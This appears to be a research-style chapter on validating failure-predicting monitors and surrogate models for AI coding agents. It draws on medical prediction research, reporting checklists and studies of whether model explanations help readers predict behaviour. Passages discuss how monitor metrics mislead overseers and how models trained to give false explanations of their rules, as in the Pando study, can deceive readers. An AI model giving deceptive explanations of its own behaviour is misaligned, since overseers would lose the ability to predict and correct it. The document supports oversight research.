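Testing both options, letting the agent continue and handing over, takes about twice as much computing as only letting it continue. In a separate test, the researchers kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra trials. The method also requires a system that can return to an earlier state, so a company would have to use a simulator or an isolated copy.

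### What past care does to a prediction

Most failure predictors learn instead from ordinary records, which include the effects of whatever people did at the time. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home would have removed the care that protected them.

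Suppose developers watch closely whenever an agent edits a database and correct its mistakes. The logs then contain few failed database runs, so a predictor trained on them rates such runs as low risk. If an overseer stops watching database runs because of that rating, more of them will fail than the predictor estimated.

Including treatment as an input to the model does not fix this. In a New Zealand model of heart disease, a woman taking blood pressure medication has a predicted five-year risk of 11%, which falls to 8% if the doctor enters that she takes none. This is probably because doctors prescribe the medication to people already at higher risk, not because it raises her risk. Developers likewise step in when an agent's run looks bad, so a model may learn to associate their help with failure. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each treatment option, using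 randomised trials or methods that correct for how doctors chose treatments. Replaying an agent's run under each option is a more direct way to do this.

### Harmful predictions that come true

Acting on a prediction can also make it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts treating only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it was helping most.

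In an invented example, half of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 30 of those 50 survive six months with or without treatment. Of the 50 with fast-growing tumours, 20 survive with treatment and 10 without. The new policy withholds treatment from the fast-growing group, so ten more patients die. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has grown.

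The paper proves when this happens in a simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no finding to split patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, and the AUROC rises if that change widens the gap in outcomes between the groups and falls if it narrows the gap. Whether the AUROC rises or falls, patients can end up better or worse off, regardless of how accurate the model was on the old data.

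Before a new agent monitor is introduced, usually nobody intervenes in runs; afterwards, the overseer intervenes in high-risk ones. In this case, a *rising* AUROC is the bad sign, as the monitor from the 100-run example shows.

| | Alarms recorded but ignored | Stepping in ruins half of falsely flagged runs | Stepping in ruins 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 70.0 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
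| Flagged runs that fail | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Unflagged runs that fail | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

If an alarm leads someone to intervene and the intervention rescues the run, the alarm counts as false and the monitor looks less accurate, whereas if the intervention ruins the run, the alarm counts as correct and the monitor looks more accurate. A team choosing between a helpful monitor and a harmful one by their AUROC in use would therefore keep the harmful one.

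van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after people start acting on it is useless for choosing treatment. If its predictions still match the outcomes in each group, then either nobody's treatment changed or the change had no effect. Real overseers do not meet the theorems' conditions exactly, since they already step in on some runs and monitors use many findings, but the effect does not depend on those details.

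### Validation after people have acted

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors acting successfully on a model's alerts. They took a published hospital model and relabelled some flagged patients as treated and saved. As treatment became more common and more effective, the measured AUROC dropped sharply, although the model had not changed. A hospital that saw this drop could retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

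One remedy is to hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may deprive patients of what has become normal care. They propose estimating the effect of treatment separately and using it to work out how many patients would have fallen ill without the alerts. The correction worked in their simulations, but it requires data on every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and nobody can fully check that none is missing.

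If a monitor affects decisions only through its alarms, the unflagged runs remain a fair test, as the constant 4.5% in the table illustrates. An overseer can therefore keep measuring how often those runs fail, without correcting the measured rate.

Flagged cases are harder to learn from if the overseer always treats them the same way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it. An overseer who stops every run above a certain predicted risk will likewise not notice when a new version of the agent could have completed those runs.

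### What trials of kidney alerts found

Randomised trials have tested hospital alerts for sudden kidney injury. These alerts detect an injury from a blood test instead of predicting one, so poor prediction is not the main reason they often fail to improve outcomes. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better patient outcomes. Three randomised trials had less favourable results, and one, from 2021, found higher death rates with alerts in non-teaching hospitals.

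*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less worsening of the injury, but not with fewer deaths. Someone who measured only whether doctors responded would have judged the alerts a clear success.

The first of the randomised trials, with about 2,400 patients, found that alerts made no overall difference. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis that looked for the patients whom alerts help most, and found them among older patients, women and people whose injury developed slowly. The analysis used uplift modelling, which estimates the difference an alert makes to each patient, the medical counterpart of intervention value. Because this finding comes from a second look at a trial with no overall effect, it needs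 its own trial before anyone relies on it.

### Fidelity as a surrogate endpoint

Such trials are expensive, while fidelity is easy to measure. If improving a surrogate model's fidelity reliably improved oversight, a team could use fidelity as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome itself, as blood pressure does for strokes.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the medical standard for surrogate endpoints to software. Suppose a company changes its AI product, for example with a new prompt, and the change scores better on an offline test. To release the change without a live experiment on users, the company needs what Schultzberg calls trial-level surrogacy, meaning that across many past changes, the effect on the offline score predicted the effect on users.

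Within a single trial, the overseer may do better on the runs that the surrogate predicts well, even if raising the surrogate's fidelity would not improve oversight. Agreement within one trial is therefore not enough. One upgrade might raise fidelity from 95% to 98% by better predicting which files the agent opens, which changes no decision. Another might leave average fidelity unchanged but correct the surrogate's errors about deleted data, which could change decisions. Schultzberg proves that each kind of surrogacy can exist without the other.

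Even a fairly strong relationship between offline scores and real effects would replace few trials. In Schultzberg's main illustration, the offline score explains 60% of the variation in real effects. If a company accepts a 10% risk of error, it can release 14% of changes and reject 6% on the offline score alone, but it still has to test the other 80% on users. Noise in 200 past experiments would also make the score appear to explain only 24% of the variation unless the analyst corrects for it.

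The relationship almost disappeared on real data. Schultzberg used 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy and had a language model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, changes in this rating explained 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks, and the method sent every headline to a live test. The weak result is unsurprising, since a headline can be informative without being tempting, but a simplified model's fidelity may be just as weakly related to what an overseer needs.

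To qualify fidelity as a surrogate endpoint, researchers would need dozens of comparable monitor upgrades, and would need to know each one's effect on fidelity and its effect on outcomes in a randomised comparison. No such collection appears to exist. Pooling very different upgrades could be misleading. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where the offline score predicts nothing within either group, yet the squared correlation is 0.81 when the groups are combined. For now, fidelity can help a team decide which monitor to test, but the test has to measure outcomes.

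### A randomised study of an agent monitor

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of a medical model to be a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to it and compares their patients' outcomes. A company could test a failure predictor for its coding agent in a similar way.

If software acts on the alarms, the company can randomise individual runs. The monitor scores every run silently, and at the first alarm a random draw decides whether it may step in for the rest of that run. Unflagged runs are treated the same in both groups, so the comparison needs only the flagged ones. In the example with a gain of 1.9 successes per 100 runs, comparing all runs would take about 9,000 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Comparing only flagged runs, where success rises from 21% to 26%, would take about 900 in each group. At 34 alarms per 100 runs, that means about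 5,300 runs in total instead of 18,000.

If the alarms go to people, the company should randomise teams rather than individual runs, as the C-spine trial randomised hospitals. A developer who receives alarms on some runs may watch the others less carefully, which would distort a comparison between runs. Randomising teams requires more data because results within a team tend to be similar. With 50 runs per team and a correlation of 0.05 between runs in the same team, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5, times as many runs as one that randomises individual runs. The trial must also count all runs, because the alarms may change how people handle the unflagged ones.

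A third group should receive the same interventions at random moments and at the same rate, to show how much the prediction itself adds.

The main outcome should be whether the agent completed the task without serious damage, as judged by someone who does not know which group the run was in. The monitor's accuracy should not be an outcome at all, since it can rise when the monitor does harm. The company should also record:

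- runs that end with no result
- damage in unflagged runs
- the time people spend on alarms
- the cost of extra computing

A trial measures only the net effect, so it can't easily distinguish a monitor that rescues 50 runs and ruins 45 from one that rescues 5 and ruins none. To tell them apart, the company can replay a sample of flagged runs in an isolated copy of the environment, with and without the intervention. It should repeat each version several times, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even without intervention.

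Before the study begins, the company should set a limit on lost successes and stop the study if it is reached. MiniMax's fall of 26 points would have shown up within a few dozen runs per group. The company also has to exclude some alarms from randomisation, because withholding them could let an agent do serious damage, such as deleting a live database. The study can withhold such alarms only where the agent is working on a copy.

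If the monitor helps, the company can keep using it while still withholding a small random share of the less serious alarms. With 1,000 alarms a month and 5% withheld, it would see how 50 flagged runs end without help. That is too few to detect a small change in one month, but 600 over a year would be enough to notice if most flagged runs had begun to succeed on their own.

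## Whether explanations help people and models predict an AI system

A surrogate with high fidelity, such as a decision tree that matches an agent's every action, could still be useless to an overseer who misreads it or who could have predicted the actions without it. Researchers test for this problem by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person or another language model can predict a system's answers.

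Most recent tests use a language model's explanations of its own answers. Such an explanation works like a small surrogate model written in words. For example, if the language model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, a reader can infer that it might answer differently for a younger patient.

### The comparison without an explanation

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each one. The researchers then took a second patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two features, such as age or blood pressure. A reader saw both patients and the model's answer for the first, and predicted its answer for the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

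The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. A reader who already predicts well has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room available:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, readers' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%. This 7.4-point gain is 28% of the 26 points needed to reach 100%.

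Reporting only the 81.4% would overstate the benefit of the explanations, because it includes correct predictions that readers could have made without them. It could also make explanations look more useful for the kind of question where they helped less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict yes-or-no answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. On questions in which the researchers had changed a quantifier, for example from "all" to "some", the volunteers were right 84% of the time with explanations and 82% without. On questions that reversed an assumption, the figures were 40% and 36%. Accuracy with explanations was therefore much higher on the quantifier questions, although the gain was only 2 points, compared with 4 points on the others. With 100 questions of each kind, neither gain is clearly different from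 zero.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which builds simple surrogates of game-playing agents, includes an extreme case. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so anyone could predict it perfectly after watching it briefly, however bad the surrogate.

### Explanations of ordinary decisions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets covering health, business and moral dilemmas. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as readers. Explanations from all 18 models helped the readers predict the model's behaviour, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%.

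Part of this gain came from readers making fewer false predictions that the model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Telling readers how rarely the model changes its answer might have produced some of the same improvement. The two strongest readers gained only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

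Most of the benefit remains when a different model writes the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and readers kept about nine-tenths of the gain. A model's own explanation was still consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, so it seems to carry some information that a model from another family lacks.

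The averages also hide failures. For 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation, though they might have got some of these wrong anyway. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

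People gained less from explanations than the machine readers did. Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 answers in 700, which could easily be chance. A study would need roughly 9,200 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. But the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

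### Explanations of unusual behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of unexpected behaviour. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model flagged odd responses, guessed at their causes, and tested each guess by editing the prompt and sampling new responses.

For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B stated the wrong output range for a short function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

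A reader then saw the original conversation and one proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by at most 15. The edits that didn't change the behaviour were hard to rule out because the investigator had considered each of them promising enough to test.

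Explanations written by two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five reader models, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of completed investigations to write better explanations. The new explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. They were specific and confident, but often wrong. Strong readers already predicted well from the conversation alone, so relying on wrong explanations could reduce their accuracy more.

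Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions did not help either, although readers paid attention to them. With one tool, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The tool mainly made the reader more inclined to answer that an edit would not change the behaviour.

### Planting a known rule in the model

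In both studies, nobody knew the model's true reasons, so the researchers could judge an explanation only by its effect on predictions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a known rule into each of 720 versions of a small language model. Each version makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, and its rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of the ten facts in the input.

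The researchers trained some of the models to explain their true rule and others to explain a false rule based on entirely different facts. They did not train the rest to give explanations. For each of these models, a reader built from two OpenAI models was given ten decisions and predicted 90 more.

| What the reader saw | True explanations | False explanations | No training in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
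| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
| Ten decisions and the best internal tool | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |

True explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points, and false ones lowered it by 1.9. The drop could be due to chance, but the false explanations still influenced the reader. It named facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The drop may have been small because the reader could check each explanation against ten real decisions. An overseer whose agent faces a new kind of task may have no such examples.

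If these figures held elsewhere, reading explanations would raise average accuracy as long as more than about 18% of models gave truthful explanations. But the average is a poor guide to safety, because a deceptive model's explanations would be wrong about the decisions an overseer most needs to predict.

The best internal tool traces which parts of the input influenced the decision. It helped about as much whether explanations were true, false or untrained. Most other internal tools barely helped.

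Because the true rule is known, Zhong and colleagues could also check whether the reader had identified the right facts. For rules with four facts and no training in explanation, the best tool raised the score for naming them from 34% to 57%, where 100% means naming all the right facts and no others. Prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. The reader often knew which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds, such as how high a price had to be to change the decision. An overseer can likewise understand roughly what an agent responds to without being able to predict its next action.

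The rules planted in *Pando*'s models are much simpler than anything that drives a coding agent's behavior, and the models have only 2 billion parameters. *Pando* is therefore more useful for rejecting a weak method than for approving a strong one.

### Whether structured inputs explain the disagreement

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because their own prompts are long and open-ended, whereas a patient record has a few named features.

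Some evidence fits this. Mayne and colleagues also tested two of their models on short written scenarios about social stereotypes. The normalised gain was 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both models in the main test.

But the subject may matter as much as the format. The moral dilemmas in the main test also had structured inputs, yet their average normalised gain was only 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Explanations made predictions about the dilemmas worse for all the Gemma models. *Pando* also uses structured inputs, and explanations from models that had not been trained to explain themselves added only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

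Explanations can also greatly improve predictions of free-text answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three models answer questions about written passages, while GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, whereas seeing short explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Some of the larger gain may arise because the reasoning reveals the answer to the follow-up question. In one example, that question is when a certain office was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions the office. One model's reasoning also improved predictions of other models' answers, by 18 points on average compared with 24 for its own.

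Mayne and colleagues, however, found that short explanations were more useful than full reasoning, which was about five times as long, so neither format is reliably better.

Explanations may instead help when a model decides for ordinary reasons, which would fit more of these results. Most models would mention age when explaining a diagnosis of heart disease, so it matters little which of them wrote the explanation. By contrast, the rules in *Pando* are arbitrary, and Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to test the same models and readers on ordinary and surprising behaviour, using both tables and free text.

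Overseers of coding agents have reason to take the negative result seriously whichever account of it is correct, because the agents' runs are open-ended and their surprising actions are the ones most likely to need a response.

### Machine readers that ignore the explanation

Validating a surrogate with language models alone is much cheaper than using people, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* how it can go wrong. They used language models to predict the answers of simpler models that classify texts, for example by identifying a person's profession from a short biography.

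In one condition, the readers knew only the task and the names of the categories, and saw no explanations or examples of the simpler model's decisions. On several datasets, they still predicted more than 70% of its answers. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the simpler model was wrong about half of them, so a reader that always gave the true category would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a reader had to predict at least 40% of the simpler model's wrong answers.

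The readers were probably sorting the texts themselves and happened to find the same ones confusing. Explanations changed few of their predictions, and telling readers to imitate the simpler model generally lowered their scores.

Comparing predictions made with and without explanations removes the credit for this shortcut, but it can make a useful explanation look useless. A reader who can do the task alone may not need the explanation, even though someone who cannot might have learned a lot from it. Similarly, a language model asked to predict whether a coding agent will fix a bug could judge the bug's difficulty and ignore the surrogate.

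An existing remedy is to hide the category names, so that readers have to predict labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues showed that this can fail by testing a sham explanation that only linked each label to its category, for example "Class 0" to "surgeon". The sham scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the simpler model assigns categories.

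They recommend including a sham explanation of this kind in every such test, using several different readers, choosing tasks that readers cannot easily solve from general knowledge, and adding extra cases where the model under study is wrong. Their readers were language models with at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

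Machine readers also differ from people. In Hong and Roth's study with volunteers, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger machine reader and 30 for a weaker one, compared with 2 for people. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker reader scored 40.5% on one kind of yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing, probably because it could decline to answer and each refusal counted as an error. The volunteers had to answer every time. When a machine reader and a volunteer both tried to predict the same AI answer, their predictions matched about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

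A team could test drafts of a surrogate on machine readers and discard the weak ones, but it cannot tell from those tests how much the final version will help overseers.

### People reading rules and weights

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, tested people on surrogates of the kind an overseer might use. Their 340 participants made 27,600 judgements about two small neural networks, one that rates wine and one that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. One group saw a decision tree, another saw a list of weights showing how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a total, and a third saw both.

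The better format depended on the data. Weights helped more with the wine data, where each feature steadily raises or lowers the rating, and the tree helped more with the mushroom data, where features combine in less regular ways. Earlier experiments had also produced conflicting results about which format people understand better, so a team should test both on its own agent.

Participants predicted the network's answers significantly worse when they had to recall the tree than when they could see it. An overseer should therefore keep a tree on screen instead of relying on training to remember it. Participants also did worse at changing a feature to alter the network's answer than at predicting that answer. Overseers face the harder task whenever they ask what would have made an agent stop. These surrogates used only six features, whereas the drone trees described earlier have about 1,800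 leaves each.

Even someone who reads a surrogate carefully will make wrong predictions where the surrogate is wrong. If a tree matches an agent on 90% of actions and a person reads it correctly 90% of the time, the person will predict about 81% of the actions (0.9 × 0.9), plus a few they get right by chance. Qian and colleagues designed a task in which people see a moment from a game together with the surrogate and predict what the agent will do. Testing a second group that sees only the game would show how many moves people can predict without the surrogate.

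Qian and colleagues also have people watch clips of the agent and the surrogate playing and rate how much they trust each one. High trust in the surrogate is desirable only if it is warranted.

### When a clear surrogate hides its own errors

One of Hong and Roth's volunteers correctly predicted a model's answer, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer inferred that the model would judge police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction. The explanation persuaded the volunteer but did not determine the model's next answer.

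*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiments on whether transparency prevents over-reliance, which means following a system even when it is wrong. About 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone received the same kind of predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them. Participants who saw a simple, transparent model predicted its output better, but they did not follow its good advice more closely. People who saw a transparent model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra detail overloaded them.

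A gain in average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a surrogate correctly predicts 90 of an agent's 100 actions, and overseers predict the same actions with and without the surrogate.

| | Surrogate is right (90 actions) | Surrogate is wrong (10 actions) | All 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers without the surrogate | 64 correct | 6 correct | 70 correct |
| Overseers with the surrogate | 88 correct | 1 correct | 89 correct |

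The surrogate raises accuracy by 19 points, but overseers now miss nine of the ten actions it gets wrong, when they missed only four of them before. Overseers may be worse off with the surrogate if one of those ten actions is deleting a database.

A test of whether a surrogate helps people predict an agent should report results separately for actions the surrogate gets right and actions it gets wrong. A random sample will contain too few errors for this. If the surrogate's fidelity is 98%, 100 random actions will include only about two errors, so the testers have to add more errors from a larger set of runs. They can then weight the results to reflect how common such errors are in ordinary use.

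The testers should randomly assign overseers to work with the surrogate or with only the agent's log. Each overseer would predict the agent's next action, state how confident they are, and decide whether to let the agent continue. Asking for a decision matters because an overseer can correctly predict that the agent will delete a file and still approve the deletion.

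## TRIPOD+AI and the reporting of validation studies

A buyer can usually learn how well a monitor did in tests only from what its builders publish. The claim that it "caught 90% of failures" means little unless the builders also report which agent failed, how many failures there were and who judged them. Medical researchers had the same problem. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, papers on prediction models often left out key facts about the methods, the patients or the model, so other researchers could not judge, test or use the model. In 2015, researchers responded with TRIPOD, a checklist of 22 items that every such paper should report.

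The 2015 checklist was mainly for regression models, which a paper can print as a formula. Machine-learning models can rarely be written that way, and readers sometimes cannot even tell which inputs a model uses. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced the checklist with one of 27 items that covers both kinds of model. They started with 65 candidate items and surveyed researchers, doctors, journal editors, regulators and others in two rounds, with 170 and then 200 respondents. An item normally needed support from 70% of respondents. The item on involving patients in the research got 69%, but the organisers kept it for a final meeting, and it became part of the checklist. The checklist also covers fairness between groups of patients and the sharing of data and code.

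This work took five years, and the organisers did not consider large language models. A separate checklist for language models in healthcare, TRIPOD-LLM, appeared in 2025. TRIPOD+AI still suits a failure predictor for a coding agent quite well, because the predictor produces a score, as a medical model does, even though the agent itself is a language model. But the checklist is for healthcare, and developers of agent monitors don't have to follow it.

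### The items that matter most for a surrogate

The checklist covers intended use early. Researchers should describe the people the model is for, who will use it and when in the course of care. For an agent monitor, this means naming the agent and its tasks, who receives the alarm and what they can do in response. Ning and colleagues argue that the stated target population determines which validation studies count. If a monitor is intended only for short Python tasks, a poor result on long JavaScript tasks is not evidence that it fails in its intended use.

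Researchers should explain where the development and test data came from, why they chose that data and when it was collected. Dates matter even more for agents than for patients, because a company may change the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name.

The outcome definition should state how and when assessors determined the outcome, and whether they were blinded to the predictions. For the Epic Sepsis Model, this item would have revealed that Epic relied on billing codes to define the outcome.

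Researchers should also justify the sample size and report the number of outcomes as well as the number of people. They should explain how they handled missing data and why they excluded anyone. Stiell and colleagues did this for the patients whose doctors skipped the head-turning test, so readers can see how much the C-spine rule's measured sensitivity depends on those patients. For an agent, the equivalent cases would be runs that crashed or timed out.

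A less obvious item in TRIPOD+AI covers any treatment that patients received. In agent logs, the equivalent of treatment is help from a developer, which can make risky runs look safe.

Full model specification means giving enough detail for someone else to make predictions for new cases. Researchers can do this by providing a formula, code, a model file or online access to the model, and they should state any restrictions on its use. Cao had to audit a substitute for EarlyEval because the public release lacked the trained predictor.

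TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to report performance with confidence intervals, but leaves the choice of measures to them. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome. They found the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, to be the only measure with neither of the two properties they looked for. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad cases caught:

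F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

F1 can be higher for a monitor with wrong probabilities than for one with correct probabilities. Suppose every run has a 40% chance of failing and nothing distinguishes one run from another. With an alarm threshold of 50%, a monitor that correctly gives each run a 40% risk never raises an alarm, so its F1 is 0. A monitor that wrongly gives each run a 60% risk flags all of them, so its precision is 40%, its sensitivity is 100%, and its F1 is 0.57.

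Finally, researchers should discuss the study's limits, such as a small or unrepresentative sample, and list any differences between the development and test data.

### Reporting, bias and early live use

TRIPOD+AI helps readers find out what researchers did. To judge whether they did it well, readers can use the 34 questions in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen concern the quality of a model's development, and 18 concern the risk of bias in its evaluation, meaning the risk that the measured performance is systematically too high or too low.

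It makes sense to assess development and evaluation separately because a fair test can show that a model is badly built, while a biased test can make a good model look better or worse than it is. For example, LeBet, the short rule set that stops failing runs, has a weakness in development because Chen and colleagues had few successful runs from which to learn its rules. But they tested the finished monitor on separate runs, which avoids one common source of bias in evaluation.

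One PROBAST+AI question is whether the inputs would be available when people use the model. The answer is no for a failure predictor that needs a run's final length. Other questions cover whether test data leaked into training and whether the people who assessed outcomes could see the inputs.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped to develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist's 17 AI-specific items, which include the system's intended users and its planned place in care. An agent monitor reaches this stage when a few developers start to receive its alarms. Their team would then report how often the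 developers followed or overrode an alarm and what happened next.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two guidelines for larger trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the plan of a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results, which should include the skills users needed and an analysis of errors. These guidelines partly fill a gap that Cowley and colleagues noted in 2019, when impact studies of clinical rules had no reporting guideline.

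### Whether checklists changed practice

The evidence that TRIPOD improved reporting is weak. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus et al., 2018) scored 146 papers from 2014, the year before TRIPOD appeared, and the median paper reported 44% of TRIPOD's items. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro et al., 2022) scored 152 papers from 2018 and 2019, and the median was 39%. Only about 5% of those later papers fully specified the model.

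Those two reviews covered different kinds of model, so they do not show that reporting got worse. *TRIPOD statement: a preliminary pre-post analysis* (2020), by Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, made a more direct comparison using 70 papers in leading medical journals. The average paper reported 74% of the items before TRIPOD and 76% soon afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. It is too early to tell whether the 2024 version has improved reporting more. An updated system for scoring adherence, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), came out only at the end of 2025.

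Collins and colleagues want journals to require a completed checklist with the page where each item appears. This would probably raise the scores, but a study can report everything and still be poor. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist is "not a quality appraisal tool". A paper that tests a model on 20 patients, ignores calibration and drops everyone with missing data can satisfy the relevant items by describing all this clearly. Researchers can even satisfy the items on protocol, registration and patient involvement by stating that there was none.

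When Andaur Navarro and colleagues used the original PROBAST to assess the same 152 papers, they judged 148 of 171 analyses to be at high risk of bias. Better reporting would have made the flaws in these analyses easier to see but would not have removed them.

The quality of a study is hard to assess without good reporting. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full assessment with the new PROBAST tool because so many of the papers it reviewed lacked the necessary details. Such an assessment would mostly have measured what the papers left out, and some of the poorly reported studies may have been sound.

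### Standards for AI evaluations

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard for how AI developers report their own tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers should report how each test relates to a realistic threat, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and how people perform on the same test. These details help readers judge whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the test was too weak to find it. STREAM does not cover monitors or surrogates, though a monitor's builders could borrow several of its items.

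The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals with validity more directly. AI companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is true of the test setting and not a product of faulty methods. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. A surrogate validated only on runs from its builders' own benchmark would have little evidence of external validity.

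The code also covers some monitors, because a classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs can be a safeguard. Companies must test whether their safeguards work as planned, whether people can get around them and whether they are likely to become less effective. But a company that buys a failure predictor for its coding agent usually has no duties under the code, and a decision tree that only predicts an agent's actions is not a safeguard. The code does not set a minimum number of failures for a test or require a calibration plot, so a company could meet it with much less detail than TRIPOD+AI calls for.

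### A TRIPOD-style report for LeBet

The table is a shortened TRIPOD+AI report for LeBet. Its right-hand column lists what the paper's main text and experimental appendices omit.

| Item | Stated | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Stop a coding agent's failing runs early to save tokens | Who would use it, and what happens to the task afterwards |
| Data source | One run on each of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, with Ministral 3 8B, split at random | Dates of the runs, and the name of the agent software |
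| Outcome | Whether the run succeeds if left to finish | How the researchers determined success, though the benchmark has its own tests |
| Sample size | 146 failures and 34 successes for building, 98 and 22 for testing | Any justification of these numbers |
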